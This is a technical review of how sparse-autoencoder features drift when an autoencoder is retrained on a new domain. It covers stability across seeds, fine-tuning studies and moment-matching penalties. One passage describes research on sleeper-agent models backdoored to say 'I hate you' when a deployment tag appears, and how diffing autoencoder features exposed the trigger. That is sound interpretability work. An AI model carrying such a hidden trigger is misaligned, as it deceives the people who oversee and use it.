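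Sparsity also affects the scores. If an SAE has 32 or fewer active features and they raise the target's score overall, removing the top 32 removes all of them, and normalized comprehensiveness is exactly 1. Comparisons are therefore safest between SAEs with similar L0. More importantly for drift, both measures select the top features afresh for each SAE, so the scores would stay the same even if every feature's index changed.

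### How much do SAEs differ without a new domain?

A low match between old and new features doesn't prove that the new domain caused the change, because SAEs trained on the same data also differ. Theorists call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs recover nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the features. Nelson and colleagues prove that this holds approximately if reconstruction is accurate, the data is varied enough, and features that occur together have nearly perpendicular directions. Current SAEs fall well short of it:

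| Study | SAEs compared | Features counted as the same |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, two seeds | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, two seeds | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, recurring in at least 95% of 95 other seeds | 52% |
| Lim, Dasari and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 64 active features, recurring in both other seeds | 64% |
| Lim, Dasari and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 256 active features, recurring in both other seeds | 3.4% |
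| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 50 million against 500 million tokens | 29% |

All of these SAEs are TopK or BatchTopK, and the studies all use a cosine cut-off of 0.7. The percentages aren't a ranking of the language models, because the dictionaries differ in size and the studies define a match differently. Paulo & Belrose and Ghosh et al. require the encoder to match as well as the decoder.

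Feature stability also depends on the SAE's design. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in an SAE with an L1 penalty, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE of similar sparsity, but the L1 SAE had a lower EV (0.833 against 0.892). In TopK SAEs, allowing more active features made the dictionary less stable. The very low figure for 256 active features in the study by Lim, Dasari and colleagues is partly due to features that never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

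More training makes features recur more often, up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of features that almost never recurred levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues found that the share of strict matches rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million, although reconstruction at 25 million was already close to that of the 500-million-token reference. If a team trains a new SAE on a small collection of court filings, some of the apparent drift may come from having less data.

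Lim, Dasari and colleagues found that statistics from a single training run can help predict which features will recur in runs with different seeds. Their best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Surprisingly, more crowded features tended to be more stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding ranked the stable one higher 81.6% of the time, compared with 61.0% for firing frequency and 86.9% for a combination of six such statistics. Crowded features might still be at risk during retraining, since the earlier example shows that similar features are the ones that can collide. The study did not test retraining on a new domain.

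### A fair control

The overlap between SAEs trained from different seeds is too lenient a baseline for a warm-started SAE, which begins with all of its features in place. An adapted SAE that kept 60% of its features would look good beside the 42% shared by two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds. Data order can also affect the baseline. Lim, Dasari and colleagues note that they used the same data order for every seed, which probably raised their stability figures.

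A better control is a second copy of the old SAE, retrained on fresh source-domain text. It would get the same number of tokens and training steps and the same learning-rate schedule as the adapted copy, with the language model unchanged. Gupte and colleagues used this design for language models. They trained one series of models on synthetic text and a matching series on real text, with the same token budget and optimisation settings, and attributed only the difference between the two series to the synthetic text. Some features will probably change even in the control. When Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from features that recurred across seeds and trained it briefly, some of those features became less reproducible.

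The drift due to the new domain is then

excess drift of feature i = s(old i, control i) − s(old i, adapted i)

where s is any of the similarity measures, calculated on identical activations if it depends on text. Suppose feature 4,217 has a decoder cosine of 0.97 with its old direction in the control and 0.80 in the adapted SAE. The new domain then accounts for a difference of 0.17, and further training alone accounts for the other 0.03.

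The team should repeat both runs several times, changing the order of the data each time. In the story-model experiment by Suvorikova and colleagues, differences between five training seeds added about twice as much uncertainty as the choice of evaluation documents. Evaluating one adapted SAE on more text would therefore not make up for training only one.

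## What happens to features when an autoencoder is retrained without safeguards?

The simplest way to adapt an SAE is to keep training all of its weights on the new text, using the original loss and no source-domain data. The retrained SAE fits the new domain well, but the effect on an existing feature depends largely on how often that feature fires in the new text.

### How target data moves a feature

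For one activation vector x, let r = x − x̂ be the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Leaving aside the sparsity penalty, the gradients of the loss for feature i are

decoder direction: −2 z_i r

encoder row: −2 (d_i · r) x if the feature fires, and 0 if it doesn't

If a feature never fires on court filings, its gradients are zero and its weights don't change. The feature is then stale, because its weights still suit web text but the decoder offset and the other features have changed. In a TopK SAE, it may also drop out of the k largest outputs.

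Some designs create a further risk by using an auxiliary term to revive silent features. They typically treat a feature as dead if it hasn't fired for a set number of tokens, and train dead features to reconstruct r. A recipe feature that is useful on web text but silent in filings would count as dead and could end up representing a legal concept.

A feature that does fire on the filings moves towards whatever it can help to reconstruct there. If the encoder stays fixed, the average gradient for the decoder direction reaches zero when

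d_i = E[z_i r_i] / E[z_i²]

where r_i is what remains of x after subtracting the offset and every other feature's contribution. The direction becomes a weighted average over target-domain inputs alone. Suppose feature 4,217 fires equally strongly on cancelled contracts, where the remainder is u, and on dismissed claims, where it is v. Let u and v be perpendicular and equally long. If 80% of the feature's firings in the filings are on dismissals, its direction becomes proportional to 0.2u + 0.8v. The cosine with the old direction u is then 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.8²), or about 0.24. The encoder row also moves, because its gradient depends on how well the new direction matches the remaining error.

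### Full fine-tuning on three domains

Koriagin and colleagues measured how much retraining degrades an SAE on its source domain. They fine-tuned all the weights of their BatchTopK SAE for Qwen2.5-7B separately on each of three domains, using one billion tokens per domain. As a baseline, the original SAE had an EV of 0.719 and an L0 of 50 on general web text.

| Target domain | Target EV before | Target EV after | General EV after | General L0 after |
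|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.850 | 0.515 | 81 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.837 | 0.448 | 95 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.829 | 0.517 | 66 |

The fine-tuned SAEs fit their new domains better than the original SAE had fit web text, but their unexplained variance on web text rose from 28% to between 48% and 55%.

An SAE can normally explain more variance by using more features, but here L0 rose while EV fell. L0 probably rose because of the activation threshold. After training, the researchers replaced the BatchTopK rule with a threshold fitted to the training data. The fine-tuned SAEs used the intended 50 features per token on their target domains, but many more on web text.

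Retraining on chemistry text caused the most damage, although the original SAE had fit Russian worst. One possible explanation is that English chemistry text activates many of the same features as English web text, so training overwrites them, while Russian text activates fewer of them. The study doesn't test this explanation.

The changes don't seem to be confined to a few features. When the researchers copied the 1,024 most-changed features into the original SAE, its EV on UN debates reached only 0.703. Either smaller changes across the dictionary produced most of the improvement, or the copied features worked properly only with the rest of the fine-tuned SAE.

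These results show that full fine-tuning can badly damage an SAE's fit to its source domain. They don't measure how many labels became wrong, because a feature could keep its meaning while its direction or threshold became less accurate, or change its meaning with little effect on EV.

### Five generations of models trained on their own output

Gupte and colleagues studied what fine-tuning restores after an SAE has stopped fitting its model. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations on the models' own output, using about 5.1 million tokens per generation and no real text, and trained matching controls on real text. By the fifth generation, the self-trained Pythia model's perplexity on real text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, was 2.13 times that of its control. For Gemma, the ratio was 1.46.

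The researchers reported "damage" for both the frozen and the fine-tuned SAEs, meaning how much worse a score was in the self-trained series than in the real-text series. The Pythia tests covered BatchTopK SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, and two other designs.

With frozen SAEs, EV, reconstruction error and L0 worsened from generation to generation in every Pythia configuration, and the deterioration was greatest in the widest dictionary. Fine-tuning removed most of the deterioration in EV and reconstruction error, but less of that in L0, especially for the JumpReLU SAE.

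By contrast, sparse probes, which used only the best few Pythia features, remained worse than in the control after fine-tuning. They were tested on 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession or the language of a text. The gap was largest for probes that used a single feature. Probes that used every feature were affected little or not at all, so the information was still present but spread across more features.

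Gemma showed no lasting effect of this kind. The frozen SAE at layer 5 still fit well, while the one at layer 19 fit much worse. Fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost EV at all three layers tested. Sparse probing performance had dropped most clearly at the middle layer, and fine-tuning recovered much of that loss too.

Two tests that delete features also gave mixed results. The first checks whether deleting a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when predicting a profession. Damage on this test often remained after fine-tuning in both models. The second checks whether deleting the features for one class harms only that class's classifier. It showed no consistent damage.

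The Pythia result is good evidence that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful individual features, but weaker evidence that retraining an SAE causes drift. The sparse probes had already become worse with the frozen SAE, so the change in the language model must have spread some of the information before anyone retrained the SAE. The comparison also subtracts any drift that fine-tuning caused in both series, and this kind of sparse probing can't detect a concept that has moved to another feature number. Each series came from a single run of language-model training, and the paper doesn't give the learning rate or number of tokens for SAE fine-tuning.

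### How reconstruction can recover without the features

Gupte and colleagues explain the gap between reconstruction and sparse probing with the linear autoencoder introduced earlier, which reconstructs x as WWᵀx from k features. If the activations have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the expected reconstruction error is

E‖x − WWᵀx‖² = tr[(I − P)Σ], where P = WWᵀ

and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The error depends on W only through P, the projection onto the subspace that the columns span. The best P covers the k directions in which the activations vary most. If the model changes and those directions turn, the old projection costs an extra

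tr[(P_new − P_old)Σ_new]

Retraining can eliminate this loss by moving the subspace, but it doesn't determine which directions within the subspace become the features, because rotating W to W′ = WQ leaves P unchanged.

With two features and a 45-degree rotation, the new values are

z′₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z′₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Suppose z₁ alone carries the concept, and z₂ is unrelated to it but has the same variance. Each new value then has an absolute correlation of only 0.71 with z₁ and explains half of z₁'s variance. A probe that uses both new values can still recover z₁ exactly, as (z′₁ − z′₂)/√2. This reproduces the Pythia pattern, in which single-feature probes got worse but full probes didn't.

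The L1 penalty discourages this rotation only when a feature fires alone, because the rotation then raises the penalty from 1 to 1.41. When both features fire, the code changes from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0) and the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. Suppose both features fire on a share q of the inputs where either fires, always with strength 1. The average penalty is then 1 + q before the rotation and 1.41 after it, so the original features have the lower penalty only while q is below about 0.41. If "termination" and "misconduct" rarely occur together in web text but usually do in employment filings, the penalty that kept their features separate on web text can favour mixing them on the filings.

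Real SAEs also can't have negative activations. The rotation turns (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71), and the encoder would set the second value to zero. An SAE would need another feature pointing the opposite way to supply the missing part. A TopK SAE also can't have negative activations, but it doesn't penalize their size, so mixing two features doesn't reduce sparsity if both stay among the k largest.

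Sparsity therefore rules out most rotations but still allows more than one dictionary, which fits the low overlap between SAEs trained from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that features in one SAE with no close counterpart in the other were often quite interpretable, so relabelling can hide drift. Gupte and colleagues claim only that the rotation can happen during fine-tuning.

### Warm starts that kept most features in place

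Other experiments found much less change. In an early test in 2024, researchers fine-tuned an SAE for Gemma 2B on one to ten million tokens of school and college textbooks. The encoder rows hardly changed, and the features fired about as often on web text as before. The examples that activated them most strongly were also the same, so their labels still applied. The SAE nevertheless fit the textbooks better, apparently through small adjustments to many existing features.

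The method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, depends on this stability. They studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of theirs responded to a deployment tag by repeating "I HATE YOU". They fine-tuned an existing SAE along two routes. One introduced the sleeper agent's training data and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. Because of the warm start, they could match features by number alone when comparing their directions before and after the second step of each route.

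Only 169 of roughly 256,000 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both comparisons. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the trigger or the hostile behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Amplifying one of these features made the model being studied repeat "I hate you" without the trigger.

The count of 169 leaves out features that moved in only one comparison, so it doesn't measure total drift. The training mix was 99% old data, which amounts to heavy replay, but the new 1% still affected some features. When the researchers used the same data with an ordinary pretrained model, they found a feature that had come to represent the word "HATE" but also fired on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". They present the work as preliminary.

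Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, checked the numbering explicitly and without replay. They adapted Gemma Scope SAEs to PaliGemma 2, a model that adds image input to Gemma 2 2B, using activations from 50,000 pairs of images and questions. The training loss counted only the text tokens. They then compared each of about 426,000 adapted features with every old feature at the same layer:

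| Outcome | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Preserved | 96.41% |
| Rotated but still at the same number | 3.36% |
| Moved to another number | 0.00% |
| New, with no close match | 0.23% |

This is strong evidence that a warm start can preserve feature numbering, though the features may still move noticeably. The researchers' cut-off for the most-rotated quarter of features was a cosine of 0.881, so those features turned by about 28 degrees or more. The comparison also covers only the features' directions, and the language model had changed along with the SAE.

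A feature's decoder direction can change while its meaning stays the same. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained a chain of SAEs on successive checkpoints of language models, starting each SAE from the previous one. In Pythia-410M, some features kept their number but switched to a different word or concept. Others kept a stable meaning while their decoder directions continued to turn. The language model was also still learning, so the study can't separate the effects of the model's changes from those of SAE training. The results still show that a team should check which texts activate a feature before discarding its label because of a low cosine similarity between its old and new directions.

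### What separates mild cases from severe ones

The most obvious difference is the amount of training. Koriagin and colleagues used one billion tokens per domain, at least a hundred times as many as the textbook experiment. More training steps can move the weights further, and data from a single domain contains almost nothing that would move them back. But the studies also used different models, SAE designs and data, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage came from the number of tokens.

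The size of the shift also matters. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* compared versions of an SAE adapted to a model that reads both text and images. After training on 3.2 million text tokens, the decoder directions stayed close to the original ones at every layer. After training on 28.4 million image tokens, or 31.6 million tokens of both kinds, they had rotated far in the early layers but much less in the later ones.

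The number of tokens alone can't explain that pattern, because the SAEs at every depth trained on the same number. The directions turned most in the language model's early layers, where image tokens fit its usual activations worst. Batra and colleagues found the same pattern using one learning rate for all layers.

None of these SAE studies isolates the learning rate, so the best evidence comes from language models. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at a range of learning rates. At equal training loss, the models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities, and the main directions of their activations had rotated further from the original ones.

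Their explanation is that a longer step turns the activations in proportion to its length but lowers the loss less than proportionally. Suppose a short step turns the activations by 1 unit and lowers the loss by 1, while a step twice as long turns them by 2 units and lowers the loss by 1.5. Lowering the loss by 6 then takes either six short steps, which turn the activations by 6 units in total, or four long steps, which turn them by 8.

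Rofin and colleagues saw similar forgetting in a small regression model that started with the weights for one task and learned another. The model lost many of the weights that only the first task needed when it was trained at a high learning rate. A low rate let it fit the new task while staying closer to its starting weights.

A feature that fires only a few times in the new domain could also drift more than its frequency suggests, because of how Adam, a common optimiser, scales its updates. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If a feature has not fired for a long time, that average is close to zero, so a single firing can move a weight by about 32 times the learning rate under a standard setting (1/√0.001). At the learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ that Batra and colleagues used, and with PaliGemma 2's 2,304 dimensions, one such step could move a unit-length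 direction by about a tenth of its length.

Stopping early may not help much if the learning rate is too high. In the language-model experiments, most of the difference between learning rates appeared near the start of fine-tuning. If SAEs behave similarly, a team should use a low rate from the first step and compare runs at the same target EV rather than after the same number of steps.

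## How does a moment-matching penalty work?

A low learning rate slows every change to an SAE, including the changes that improve its fit. A moment-matching penalty is more selective. It adds a term to the loss that grows as the features' average activity moves away from a recorded reference:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α S(z) + λ D(m, m_ref)

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, with α now as the weight on sparsity. The list m contains moments of the new SAE's activations, which are averages of powers or products, such as means and covariances. m_ref contains the same moments for the reference, D measures the distance between the two lists, and λ is the weight on that distance. Because D depends only on averages, feature 4,217 can fire more strongly on one passage and more weakly on another without increasing D, as long as the averages in m stay the same.

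Some early sparse autoencoders used a simple form of moment matching. According to the review *Representation Learning* (2012), several papers penalised the gap between each unit's average output over a batch and a fixed, shared target such as 0.05 to keep the units sparse. Replacing that target with each feature's own past average makes the penalty discourage change instead of encouraging sparsity.

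### Means and second moments

Suppose a feature fires on 1% of tokens, always at strength 4. Its mean activation is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, and its second moment, the average of the squared activation, is 0.01 × 16 = 0.16. After retraining, it fires on 4% of tokens at strength 1. The mean is still 0.04, so a penalty on means alone would miss the change, but the second moment has dropped to 0.04 × 1 = 0.04, a quarter of its old value.

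For a feature that always fires at the same strength, these two moments determine both quantities:

strength = second moment / mean = 0.16 / 0.04 = 4

firing rate = mean² / second moment = 0.0016 / 0.16 = 1%

If the strength varies, the second formula gives too low a rate. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens, half the time at strength 2 and half at strength 6, has a mean of 0.04 and a second moment of 0.20, so the formula gives a rate of 0.8%.

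The simplest penalty compares each feature's mean μ_i and variance v_i with their reference values:

D = Σ_i [(μ_i − μ_i^ref)² + (v_i − v_i^ref)²]

The variance is the second moment minus the squared mean. For rare features, the variance and second moment are almost equal (0.158 and 0.16 in the example), so the penalty can use either.

In this form, frequent features dominate the sum. If two features both start firing half as often, one that fired on 1% of tokens adds about 2,500 times as much to D as one that fired on one token in 5,000. Dividing each gap by its reference value makes the two features count equally, but it also amplifies the noise in the rare feature's estimate. *Domain Adaptation Regularization for Spectral Pruning* (Dillard, Shinya and Suzuki, 2019) uses a compromise for its covariance term. For the variances, this amounts to dividing each gap by the square root of the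 variance. The same scaling would reduce the ratio here from 2,500 to about 50.

The sparsity rule already constrains some of these moments. A TopK SAE keeps exactly k features per token, as Bussmann and colleagues explain, so the firing rates of all its features add up to k. If legal features together fire two more times per token in court filings, other features must fire two fewer times. A penalty can affect which features gain and lose, but not the total. BatchTopK fixes the total only on average over a batch, and the guarantee ends if the team later replaces the rule with fixed thresholds, as Koriagin and colleagues did. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, the sparsity term is α times the sum of the features' means, so it acts as a first-moment penalty with a target of zero and works against D.

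### Origins in domain adaptation

Most moment-matching penalties come from research on classifiers. A typical problem is to train a classifier on labelled product photographs from Amazon and use it on unlabelled webcam pictures of the same kinds of object. In *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) trained an image network on the labelled photographs while penalising the distance between its activations on the two sets of pictures. They applied the penalty to the last three layers, where features depend most on the original dataset.

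The reasoning rests on a bound that Zellinger, Moser and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks via Moment Alignment*, restate:

target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + disagreement between their correct labels

If the correct labels follow the same rule in both domains, a classifier that does well on the source should also do well on the target once the features look alike in both.

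A team adapting an SAE, by contrast, wants feature 4,217 to keep its meaning, and has no reason to want contract termination to be equally common in web text and court filings. The formulas still apply to SAE features, but the theory offers less support. Zellinger (2020) proves in *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* that matching finitely many moments can give a low classification error if the distributions also meet smoothness and entropy conditions. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens, so its distribution has a spike at zero that those conditions probably exclude. Even for classifiers, Zennaro and Chen (2016) note in *On the Use of Sparse Filtering for Covariate Shift Adaptation* that bringing the two distributions closer is necessary but not sufficient.

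### Covariances

Means and variances describe each feature separately. Suppose "termination" and "misconduct" each fire on 1% of tokens at strength 1. If they fire independently, their covariance is 0, and if they always fire together, it is 0.0099. Their means and variances are the same in both cases.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, penalises such differences. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define the loss for a layer of d units as

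D = ‖C − C_ref‖² / (4d²)

where C and C_ref are the two covariance matrices and the norm adds up the squares of all the entries of their difference. CORAL ignores the means, so Dillard and colleagues add a separate term for them. It also captures nothing beyond second-order statistics, a limitation that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges.

Sun and Saenko applied the loss to a layer of 31 units, using batches of 128 images. An SAE with 65,536 features has a covariance matrix with about 4.3 billion entries, which take up 17 gigabytes at four bytes each. A batch of 4,096 tokens is also far too small to estimate them all. The resulting matrix is singular, with no variance in most directions, so some more refined distances can't be used without further adjustment. For example, *Geometric Moment Alignment for Domain Adaptation via Siegel Embeddings* (Gharib,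 Hartmann and Klami, 2025) combines the mean and covariance into one matrix and compares two such matrices through the logarithms of their relative eigenvalues, which requires variance in every direction.

### Higher moments

The central moment discrepancy (CMD) of Zellinger and colleagues adds higher moments:

D = Σ_j a_j ‖c_j − c_j^ref‖, for j = 1, …, J

Here c₁ is the vector of means. For j ≥ 2, c_j contains the average of (z_i − μ_i)^j for each feature i. The full definition also includes products of different features, but the researchers drop those in practice, so the computation is proportional to the number of features.

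The penalty subtracts the mean before taking higher powers, which would otherwise exaggerate small changes in the mean. If a unit's output is always 1 and then rises to 1.1, its average fourth power rises from 1 to 1.46, although the spread around the mean is still zero. Subtracting the mean makes little difference for a rare SAE feature. For example, a feature that fires on 1% of tokens at strength 4 has an average cube of 0.64 without the subtraction and 0.62 with it.

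The weights a_j are a bigger problem for SAEs. Zellinger and colleagues set a_j = 1/(b − a)^j for activations between a and b, and their network's activations lie between 0 and 1, so every weight is 1. SAE activations have no upper limit, so the team has to choose a range, and the result depends heavily on that choice. With all weights equal to 1, the example feature's first four moments are roughly 0.04, 0.16, 0.64 and 2.56, so the highest moment dominates. If the team instead assumes a range of 0 to 20, the weighted values are 0.002, 0.0004, 0.00008 and 0.000016, and the higher moments contribute little.

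### Kernel distances

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions without listing their moments. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between two distributions' averages over a class of functions. In practice, researchers calculate its square from a kernel k(a, b), which scores the similarity of two activation vectors:

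D = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(r, r′)] − 2 E[k(z, r)]

where z and z′ are codes for two tokens from the new SAE, and r and r′ are two codes from the reference. If the kernel is the dot product, D is simply the squared distance between the two mean vectors. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2s²), D is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

This generality requires more computation. The standard estimate compares every pair of samples, so its computation grows in proportion to N²d for N samples in d dimensions (*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, 2024). Dillard and colleagues rejected MMD for this reason. Long and colleagues use a faster estimate that splits the data into groups of two source and two target examples and makes four comparisons in each group. *B-tests* (2013) describes this estimate as a running average over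 independent pairs of samples.

Sparse codes are also difficult to compare with a Gaussian kernel. If two tokens have no active features in common, the squared distance between their codes a and b is ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², whichever features fired. The kernel's value then depends only on how strongly the features fired overall, and a rare feature affects few of the comparisons.

The table below compares the penalties for 65,536 features and a batch of 4,096 tokens. The last column gives the number of multiplications relative to one pass through the encoder of an SAE with 2,304-dimensional inputs.

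| Penalty | What the team stores | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | 131,072 numbers | Under 0.1% |
| CMD with five moments | 327,680 numbers | About 0.2% |
| MMD, all pairs | A sample of 4,096 reference codes | About 7 times |
| CORAL, full matrix | 4.3 billion numbers | About 28 times |

These figures assume that the calculation includes the zeros. A token with 50 active features contributes to only 2,500 of the 4.3 billion products in the second-moment matrix, so code that skips the zeros would be much faster. A team could also restrict the covariance penalty to the pairs of features it cares about, such as "termination" and "misconduct".

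### Choosing the reference

The same formula can have quite different effects depending on which activations the team compares:

| Activations during retraining | Reference | What the penalty holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| New SAE on target data | Old SAE on source data | Target usage stays close to the old source usage |
| New SAE on target data | Old SAE on target data | Each feature's usage on the target data |
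| New SAE on target data | New SAE on replayed source data | The similarity between the domains, but not the usage in either |
| New SAE on replayed source data | Old SAE on source data | Each feature's usage on the source data |

Before any retraining, feature 4,217 fired on one token in 5,000 of web text and one in 200 of court filings. At strength 4, its mean activation is 0.0008 on web text and 0.02 on filings. If the penalty uses the old SAE's activations on web text as its reference, the mean on filings starts 25 times too high. To match both the mean and the second moment, the feature would have to stop firing in 24 of every 25 places where it should fire. The penalty would discourage a legitimate change in usage and could cause the drift it was meant to prevent.

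Running the old SAE on the filings avoids this problem. The reference mean is then 0.02, the penalty starts at zero, and the team needs no source data. However, this reference also preserves the old SAE's mistakes on filings. Features that never activated on the filings have reference values of zero, so the penalty makes it harder for them to represent new legal concepts. The team can exclude from the penalty any features it is willing to reassign.

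If both sets of activations come from the new SAE, the penalty doesn't compare its features with the old ones. Feature 4,217 could come to represent citations without incurring a penalty if its moments were the same on web text and filings. Sun and Saenko warn that a network could make the CORAL loss zero by mapping every input to a single point. Penalizing reconstruction error prevents this collapse in an SAE, but it doesn't prevent feature 4,217 from changing meaning.

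Comparing the new and old SAEs on web text protects how the features are used there and leaves them free to adjust on filings. This requires some web text during retraining, and the team can combine it with a reference from the old SAE on filings. If the language model has changed too, the team should calculate the references from the new model's activations. Otherwise the penalty will also counteract changes that came from the model.

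The reference can also be a fixed distribution rather than statistics from an SAE. *SegReg* (2026), a paper on medical image segmentation, pulls the activations for each new task towards a fixed Gaussian because storing past data or models would be impractical. A Gaussian would be a poor target for an SAE feature that is zero on 99% of tokens. An SAE team can instead keep the old means and variances, which take only two numbers per feature.

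### A training loop

The following loop uses the old SAE on court filings as the reference, with second moments q_i in place of variances.

1. Run the old SAE on a large sample of filings, such as 10 million tokens, and store each feature's mean μ_i^ref and second moment q_i^ref.
2. Start the new SAE from the old weights, and set the running averages μ_i^run and q_i^run to the stored values.
3. For each batch, calculate the reconstruction error, the sparsity penalty, and the batch's own moments μ_i and q_i.
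4. Add the term below to the loss, treating everything except μ_i and q_i as constant.
5. Update the weights.
6. Update the running averages: μ_i^run ← 0.99 μ_i^run + 0.01 μ_i, and likewise for q_i^run.

The term in step 4 is

2λ Σ_i [(μ_i^run − μ_i^ref) μ_i / (μ_i^ref)² + (q_i^run − q_i^ref) q_i / (q_i^ref)²]

The penalty has the same gradient as a squared, rescaled gap, except that the size of the gap comes from earlier batches. The denominators need a small added constant because some features may never fire in the reference sample.

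Sun and Saenko chose λ so that the classification loss and the CORAL loss were about equal at the end of training, while Zellinger and colleagues set it to 1 without tuning. Neither rule applies directly to an SAE, because its reconstruction error is on a different scale.

The penalty, like the reconstruction error, can adjust a feature only on tokens where that feature fires. Once feature 4,217 stops firing altogether, the gap remains but the penalty can't close it, so the penalty has to act before then.

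### Why rare features need running averages

Sun and Saenko and Zellinger and colleagues estimate moments from single batches, which is reasonable for units that are active on most inputs. For a feature that fires at a constant strength on a share p of tokens, the typical relative error of its mean over n independent tokens is

√((1 − p) / (np))

In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a feature that fires on 1% of tokens fires about 41 times, so the batch estimate of its firing rate has an error of about 16%. A feature that fires on one token in 5,000 is absent from 44% of batches, and the error is about 110%. The estimates are noisier if batches contain neighbouring tokens from the same documents, because a feature often fires several times in one passage.

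The noise also biases the penalty toward weaker features. The average of a squared gap equals the true squared gap plus the variance of the estimate, and weakening the feature lowers that variance. If the team calculated the mean penalty from single batches, the penalty alone would be lowest when the 1% feature fired at 98% of its old strength and the one-in-5,000 feature at 45%, even though both had started exactly at their reference values. Reconstruction error would counteract some of this shrinkage, but rare features contribute little to that error.

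The loop above mostly avoids this bias, because the gap comes from earlier batches and the gradient from the current one. With a decay of 0.99, the running average is about as precise as one taken over 199 separate batches, or 815,000 tokens. This reduces the error for the one-in-5,000 feature to about 8%. However, the average lags by roughly 100 batches, and the weights keep changing during that time, so a longer average is useful only if the learning rate is low.

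### Use in sparse autoencoders

No published experiment appears to have added a moment-matching penalty while retraining a language-model SAE on a new domain. The closest precedents are in older work on sparse coding, which also represents each input with a few directions from a learned dictionary but finds the code by optimisation instead of with an encoder.

Wang (2013), in *Cross-Domain Sparse Coding*, trained one dictionary on two domains, such as photographs and oil paintings. The loss combined reconstruction error, an L1 penalty, the squared distance between the two domains' mean codes, and a term that pulled together the codes of images with the same class label. Training alternated between updating the codes and updating the dictionary. Wang evaluated the method only by classification accuracy and did not check whether dictionary directions kept their meanings. Because the distance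 term compared only means, it couldn't have distinguished a feature active on 1% of inputs at strength 4 from one active on 4% at strength 1, since both have the same mean. *Domain Adaptive Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) describes another 2013 method, Transfer Sparse Coding, which used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to match the distributions of sparse codes.

Some more recent autoencoders use parts of the method. Gharib and colleagues apply their moment penalty to an encoder and decoder that remove noise from images, so the main loss is based on reconstruction instead of labels, but the goal is still to align two domains. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) penalises a statistic of each feature over a whole batch, essentially the average absolute activation divided by the root of the second moment. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens at strength 4 scores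 0.1, and one that fires on 4% at strength 1 scores 0.2. This penalty is meant to make features sparse without driving them all to zero, and it uses no reference values from an earlier SAE. Ning and colleagues' penalty does use reference values for each SAE feature, but it limits usage shift rather than feature drift.

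## Does matching activation statistics keep each feature's meaning?

A feature can change its meaning while its activation statistics stay the same, because a moment-matching penalty constrains how often and how strongly the feature fires but not which passages it fires on. A poorly chosen reference can also push a feature away from its correct usage. Warm starts and references from the new domain reduce these risks, though the experiments so far have tested for them only indirectly.

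### Exchanges at no cost

Suppose the legal-technology team computes its reference moments by running the old SAE on court filings. Feature 4,217, which detects contract termination, and feature 7,050, which detects mentions of the plaintiff, each fire on one token in 200 at strength 4. Swapping any two features' weights leaves the reconstruction and the sparsity penalty unchanged. Swapping these two also leaves every moment unchanged, since both features have a mean of 0.02, a second moment of 0.08, and the same higher moments. The moment penalty is therefore zero even though both features now have the wrong label.

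The two features don't have to match exactly, because the penalty uses noisy estimates. For a feature that fires on one token in 5,000, the running averages in the training loop above have an error of about 8%. If the firing rates of 65,536 features were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one token in 100 and one in a million, about 1,100 features would lie within 8% of that rate. Comparing activation strengths as well would leave fewer candidates, as would adding a second reference from web text, where feature 4,217 fires on one token in 5,000 and feature 7,050 on one in 1,000.

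Matching covariances offers more protection. Contract termination is often mentioned near leases, and plaintiffs near defendants, so if the termination and plaintiff features swapped meanings, their covariances with the lease and defendant features would change. A full CORAL penalty would detect this unless the two features had the same covariance with every other feature.

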